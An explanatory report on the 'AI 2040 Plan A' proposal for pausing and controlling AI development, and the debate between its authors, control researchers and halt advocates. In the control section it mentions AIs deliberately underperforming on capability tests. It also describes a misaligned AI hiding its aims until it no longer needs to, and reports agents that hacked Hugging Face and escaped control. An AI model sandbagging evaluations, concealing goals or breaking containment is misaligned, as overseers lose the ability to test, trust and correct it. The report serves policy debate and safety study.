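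The expert AIs would first help researchers make AIs they could trust to do honest alignment research. People could then put tens of billions of researcher-years into aligning superintelligence. Greenblatt suggested something similar to Wentworth's readers in 2025, but in this plan a treaty would give researchers the years they need to test the successor AIs.

Under AI 2040 Plan A, if people are very sure around 2040 that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs control over things like nuclear weapons. The AIs then build superintelligence. If alignment is still unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely, and the plan would become a halt with much more capable AIs than those of 2026.

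According to 80,000 Hours, the authors put the chance of something like AI 2040 Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo cites about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. He compares that to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Scher and colleagues at MIRI had called a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, so by their standard the plan would be too dangerous even if governments adopted it. Kokotajlo defends the plan by arguing that every alternative is worse.

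### Why the authors don't recommend stopping now

The authors also sketch four alternatives, as Zvi Mowshowitz summarised in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*. In Plan B, the United States sabotages rival projects to gain time. In Plan C, the leading developer gives up some of its lead to be more careful. Plan D is the race to superintelligence, and Mowshowitz thought the world was mostly still following it. Plan S, "Shut It All Down", is a halt. Greenblatt's 2025 ranking also used the letters A to D but had no Plan S.

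AI 2040 expresses sympathy for Plan S but says it would be hard to win support for and would probably break down. It argues that an agreement lasts longer if it keeps making progress and benefits people along the way.

Alexander gave four reasons for not going too slowly. Agreements between rivals decay, as the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia did after a few decades. China might have hidden 1.5 percent of its chips, and the AI Futures Project calculates that these could produce a dangerous military AI after somewhat more than ten years. Chips and algorithms will improve until a university could train such an AI, and no inspector could find every university-sized computer. Finally, the longer people wait, the more likely they are to suffer a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that AI might have helped prevent.

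Two of these reasons, hidden chips and improving hardware, assume that the world can still make chips after the deal. A halt that also closed the chip factories would weaken both. The decay of agreements is a harder problem for halt advocates, since it applies to anything governments have to keep up for decades.

The AI 2040 authors are less convinced that superintelligence is unavoidable than summaries of their plan imply. In the comments under the AI Futures Project's announcement on LessWrong, one of them wrote that Plan S was "a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A". Axios' *First look* (2026), however, said that people can't stave off superintelligence but can slow it down. PauseAI considers that belief self-fulfilling, and a campaigner who read only Axios could reasonably conclude that the authors were spreading it.

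That sentence comes close to the endorsement that might be demanded of them, although it appears in a comment thread and not on the plan's opening page. Control researchers also publicly supported strong government restrictions. In a remark that Mowshowitz quotes, Greenblatt said that AI 2040 Plan A wasn't likely to happen but that pushing for something like it seemed worthwhile. He thought even a badly executed version would help, because verification and transparency would achieve a lot by themselves. Shlegeris called the plan the best summary of the possible plans for preventing an AI catastrophe.

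### Soares hopes for a change of course

Nate Soares of MIRI also praised AI 2040 Plan A, calling it the "best concrete vision of a positive future I've ever seen spelled out" in a response that Mowshowitz reproduced. Soares said that he and the plan's authors agreed on quite a lot.

He doubted that it would work as written. He expected people working with AIs on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thought the honest answer was probably that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods and that everyone should back off. But he thought people probably wouldn't listen and would push on.

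But attempting AI 2040 Plan A didn't look completely fatal to him, because it might produce evidence that convinced world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he thought "has a shot". He could imagine humanity making the switch and surviving if it was especially competent and lucky, and heeded the warning signs.

Wentworth had given a similar reason to expect wrong answers, but he was imagining a company in a hurry. AI 2040 Plan A removes much of that hurry by giving researchers years to check the AIs' proposals, and every rival and university could read them too. If people still couldn't tell a good proposal from a bad one, the extra time would help only if somebody admitted this and kept the pause going. Soares doubts that anyone would, even though the plan allows a longer pause.

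The chance of survival under AI 2040 Plan A can depend heavily on whether leaders recognise that the plan won't work and switch to a halt. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the plan has a 10 percent chance of working as written. If it won't work, leaders recognise this and switch to a halt in one case out of five, and the halt succeeds 80 percent of the time. The overall chance of survival is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 24 percent, and more than half of that comes from the switch. If leaders recognised the problem and switched in three cases out of five, the chance would be about 53 percent.

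Leaders might find it easier to switch than Soares fears, because the AIs that fund the dividend could keep running during a longer pause. But if Soares is right about alignment, those AIs might be dangerous too, and shutting them down would cost most people their income.

Soares's response doesn't count as rejection, since he sees some good in attempting the plan. It is closer to tolerance as a hedge, but he values the plan mainly because it might lead to a halt, rather than as a fallback in case a halt fails. He also didn't demand an endorsement. He was speaking for himself, and his praise doesn't commit MIRI to the plan.

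The annotations to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Soares's book with Yudkowsky, are a typical example of campaigners tolerating an approach they don't recommend. They advise governments against smaller steps that only keep the option of a halt open, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. They add that MIRI's technical governance team is still working on proposals for governments that prefer such steps, in case the proposals help.

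Soares's hope is also the opposite of Kulveit's worry that control would deprive the public of warnings. In AI 2040 Plan A, the controlled AIs would help produce the warning, companies would have to publish it, and governments already inspecting each other's data centres would hear about it.

### How long control has to last

Several readers doubted the part of the plan that depends on control. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement found it hard to take seriously a world where millions of human-level AIs exist and humanity can still choose, ten years later, whether to hand over power.

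A defender of the plan replied that the disagreement had to be about one of two claims. The first was that companies that had to publish their research and weren't racing could make a convincing safety case, based on control, for AIs up to about the level of top human experts. The second was that people would then solve alignment adequately within a couple of years. The defender argued that the pause would have to last longer if the second claim was false, and that governments would have to pause at whatever lower level control still worked if the first was false.

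The commenter thought AI might already have passed that level, and suspected that OpenAI's o-series reasoning models had been the point of no return. If so, governments would need to halt AI development at once and perhaps reverse some of it, a stricter demand than most campaigners make.

Halt advocates could accept the defender's rule and still want to stop earlier, because someone has to find out where control stops working. The plan is to build deliberately misaligned AIs under extreme precautions, measure how well they hack and manipulate people, and make sure they aren't skilled enough to escape. An AI that deliberately performed badly in those tests would make control appear to work on more capable AIs than it does.

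### Fewer chips or slower ideas

Some of the people who worked on AI 2040 Plan A would have preferred a different plan. A commenter from Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, said he had spent many months on it and his colleague Ray had spent even longer. The commenter was apparently Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, and Ray was evidently Raymond Arnold, who had argued that a global shutdown would be simpler. The commenter said it was not the best plan he had seen, but it was the best that anyone had written up in such detail.

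Someone replied that Habryka seemed to prefer a version of Plan S that would gain more than 25 years. Habryka agreed, but he also liked a variant of AI 2040's Plan A in which governments severely restricted the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. AI 2040 proposes roughly the opposite. Habryka thought that restricting chips would, by itself, provide 15 to 30 years in many possible worlds.

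Another commenter went further and asked why governments with so much political will couldn't dismantle the chip supply chain. The commenter suggested destroying many of the existing AI chips, the factories that make them, the most advanced machines in those factories and the equipment for building such machines. Governments could also disperse the engineers so that the companies lost their accumulated knowledge. If the deal then collapsed, the commenter thought it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier AIs again, and diplomats could use that time to revive the deal.

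This directly answers AI 2040's main argument against Plan S, which is that a halt will end and the race will resume. Without chips, there could be no race for at least a decade. The proposal's author also thought the world would probably become more peaceful and democratic in the meantime, as Europe has since 1926.

One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as AI 2040 Plan A or better, but worried about covert projects. A secret project with 100,000 AI chips might get ahead of everyone unless the world was full of legal data centres with far better AI, in which case it would gain little advantage. The author imagined negotiators in 2040 still failing to agree on how to restart AI development while a secret laboratory was a few years from automating AI research, having made its algorithms 10 or 100 times more efficient since 2030.

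The commenter was less worried. They thought governments frightened enough to blow up their own chip factories wouldn't want a secret project. They put the chance of spies discovering one at more than 70 percent, and thought the other powers would then very likely bomb it. They also believed that most AI chips break after about five years of use and that a secret project couldn't buy replacements.

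Chips would wear out, but perhaps not fast enough to offset better algorithms. Suppose half the surviving chips failed every three years. After ten years, about 10,000 of the project's original 100,000 would still work. With algorithms 10 times better, they could do as much as the original 100,000 did, and with algorithms 100 times better, they could do ten times as much. A government enforcing this kind of halt would still have to stop people from improving algorithms in secret.

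Finally, the commenter argued that a successful cheat under AI 2040 Plan A could try to take over huge data centres and an army of robots that already existed. In a world without them, a secretly built AI would have to build its own industry, and people would notice.

Another commenter argued that even if the United States and China both feared AI, each could still gain an advantage by going slightly past whatever limit they had agreed on. Greater fear, in this view, would only make them choose a lower limit. The commenter who wanted to dismantle the industry answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them.

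The commenter also despaired of the proposed alternative of having regulators slow the improvement of algorithms. They imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper on a training method that supposedly makes its AI more pleasant to use, but which academics suspect also makes it smarter. In this scenario, an American agency with 200 staff has to investigate while also dealing with complaints about biased models and a data centre that harms fish. By the time somebody reaches the president, rival companies have copied the method and AIs may be showing more signs of scheming. The commenter didn't think regulators could slow progress more than twofold this way, and trusted governments much more to control physical objects such as chips and factories.

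In a separate thread, a commenter objected that Plan S, as written, let chip factories grow and chip research continue during the halt. Like Greenblatt earlier, the commenter worried about the computing power that would build up, and thought it might make the halt do more harm than good. The commenter wanted to cut the number of chips and ban research into more efficient ones, so that when governments ended the halt, the world would have too little computing power for anyone to develop AI quickly.

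### Publishing the research or banning it

Halt advocates differ most sharply from AI 2040 Plan A over what researchers may tell one another. MIRI's draft agreement would restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, whereas AI 2040 Plan A would require a company that did such research to publish it.

One commenter thought publication could be fatal because researchers who could communicate freely would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest computers. It would then no longer matter who controlled the big data centres. The commenter wanted governments to dissolve the AI companies and ban anyone from funding or training AI researchers or, failing that, to treat such knowledge like nuclear secrets. They put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of human control at 98 percent if the companies kept making steady progress.

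This commenter rejected nearly everything AI companies do, including work on safety cases, but approved of how MIRI, Wentworth and a few others did safety research, partly because it needed hardly any computing power. The commenter admitted to only skimming the plan.

One author was open to stricter limits if the political will appeared, but thought a ban on sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases. A commenter asked what would happen if American and Chinese officials shared the secret of a very efficient superintelligence. Each government could then run it without the other knowing. The commenter conceded that this would still be very bad, putting the chance of extinction within three years at 95 percent, and valued secrecy mainly for the delay.

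AI 2040 doesn't rely on publication alone to slow research down. According to a commenter, Romeo Dean said on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulators. This makes the story about the overworked agency more damaging, because the plan depends on the regulators it describes.

### Who would still be in charge

Some readers wanted an earlier stop even if control worked, because they feared people would gradually lose power. One asked whether humanity hadn't already been disempowered by 2031 in the scenario, given how much it had handed to AIs. Another wanted to stop general AI development as soon as possible, allow a few specialised uses such as drug development, and give society 50 to 100 years to absorb the AI of 2026. This reader thought most people wouldn't want to live in the scenario's utopia, and that no amount of money would make up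 for the problems it created.

Kokotajlo shares part of this fear. He thinks governments have less reason to care about citizens who don't work and are "just mouths to feed", and he lists job losses and concentrated power among the dangers of racing. AI 2040 Plan A is meant to reduce the concentration of power by spreading AI across many companies and countries. But 92 percent of Americans would still be without jobs, and they would depend on the government continuing to pay them. A reader asked whether the government could decide to stop. Under Plan S, most people would keep the bargaining power that comes from doing work that others need.

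An author and a commenter also disagreed about what people would do with a long halt. The commenter wanted to use it to make people more intelligent, then let those people make the decisions about superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares held a similar view in 2024. The commenter thought humanity might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon.

The author doubted that enhancement would help so much, arguing that raising most of humanity's intelligence would take at least two generations, and probably much longer because many people would find the idea abhorrent. The author added that cleverer people might build superintelligence sooner, since many people at Anthropic and OpenAI are already highly intelligent. The commenter answered that most enhanced people would probably want to stop those who raced to build it, which would make the length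 of the halt less important than who is alive when it ends.

### After OpenAI's agents got out

In 2026, AI companies' agents accessed external systems without authorisation, and in July OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Kokotajlo considered the hack a real example of losing control of an AI. He thought researchers had already seen its elements separately, but this time they occurred together and outside the laboratory. He expected future AIs with longer-term goals to fail much more ambitiously.

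His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, expected OpenAI to learn from the incident and asked why companies couldn't keep fixing such problems as they appeared. Kokotajlo answered that some failures may stay hidden until it is too late, because a misaligned AI that understands its situation may conceal its aims until it no longer has to. Companies might also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and retrain a model from scratch, he said, and these delays would add up to more than a few months. He thought even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if people did the research alone.

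The hack is some evidence against a plan that relies on containing far more capable AIs. But OpenAI was competing with other companies, and its test environment was very different from a data centre with slow connections, foreign auditors and monitoring by rival AIs. The incident is therefore better evidence of how carefully companies contain their AIs during a race than of how well governments could do it without one. Control researchers can cite it when asking companies to adopt better safeguards immediately, and halt campaigners can reply that the race is the reason companies haven't.

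Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would slow both countries, because Chinese progress largely follows American progress. One measure he supports would require companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 percent for research and development. PauseAI doesn't ask for a unilateral pause, so on this point Kokotajlo, who wrote a fallback plan, would have one country act sooner than the campaigners would.
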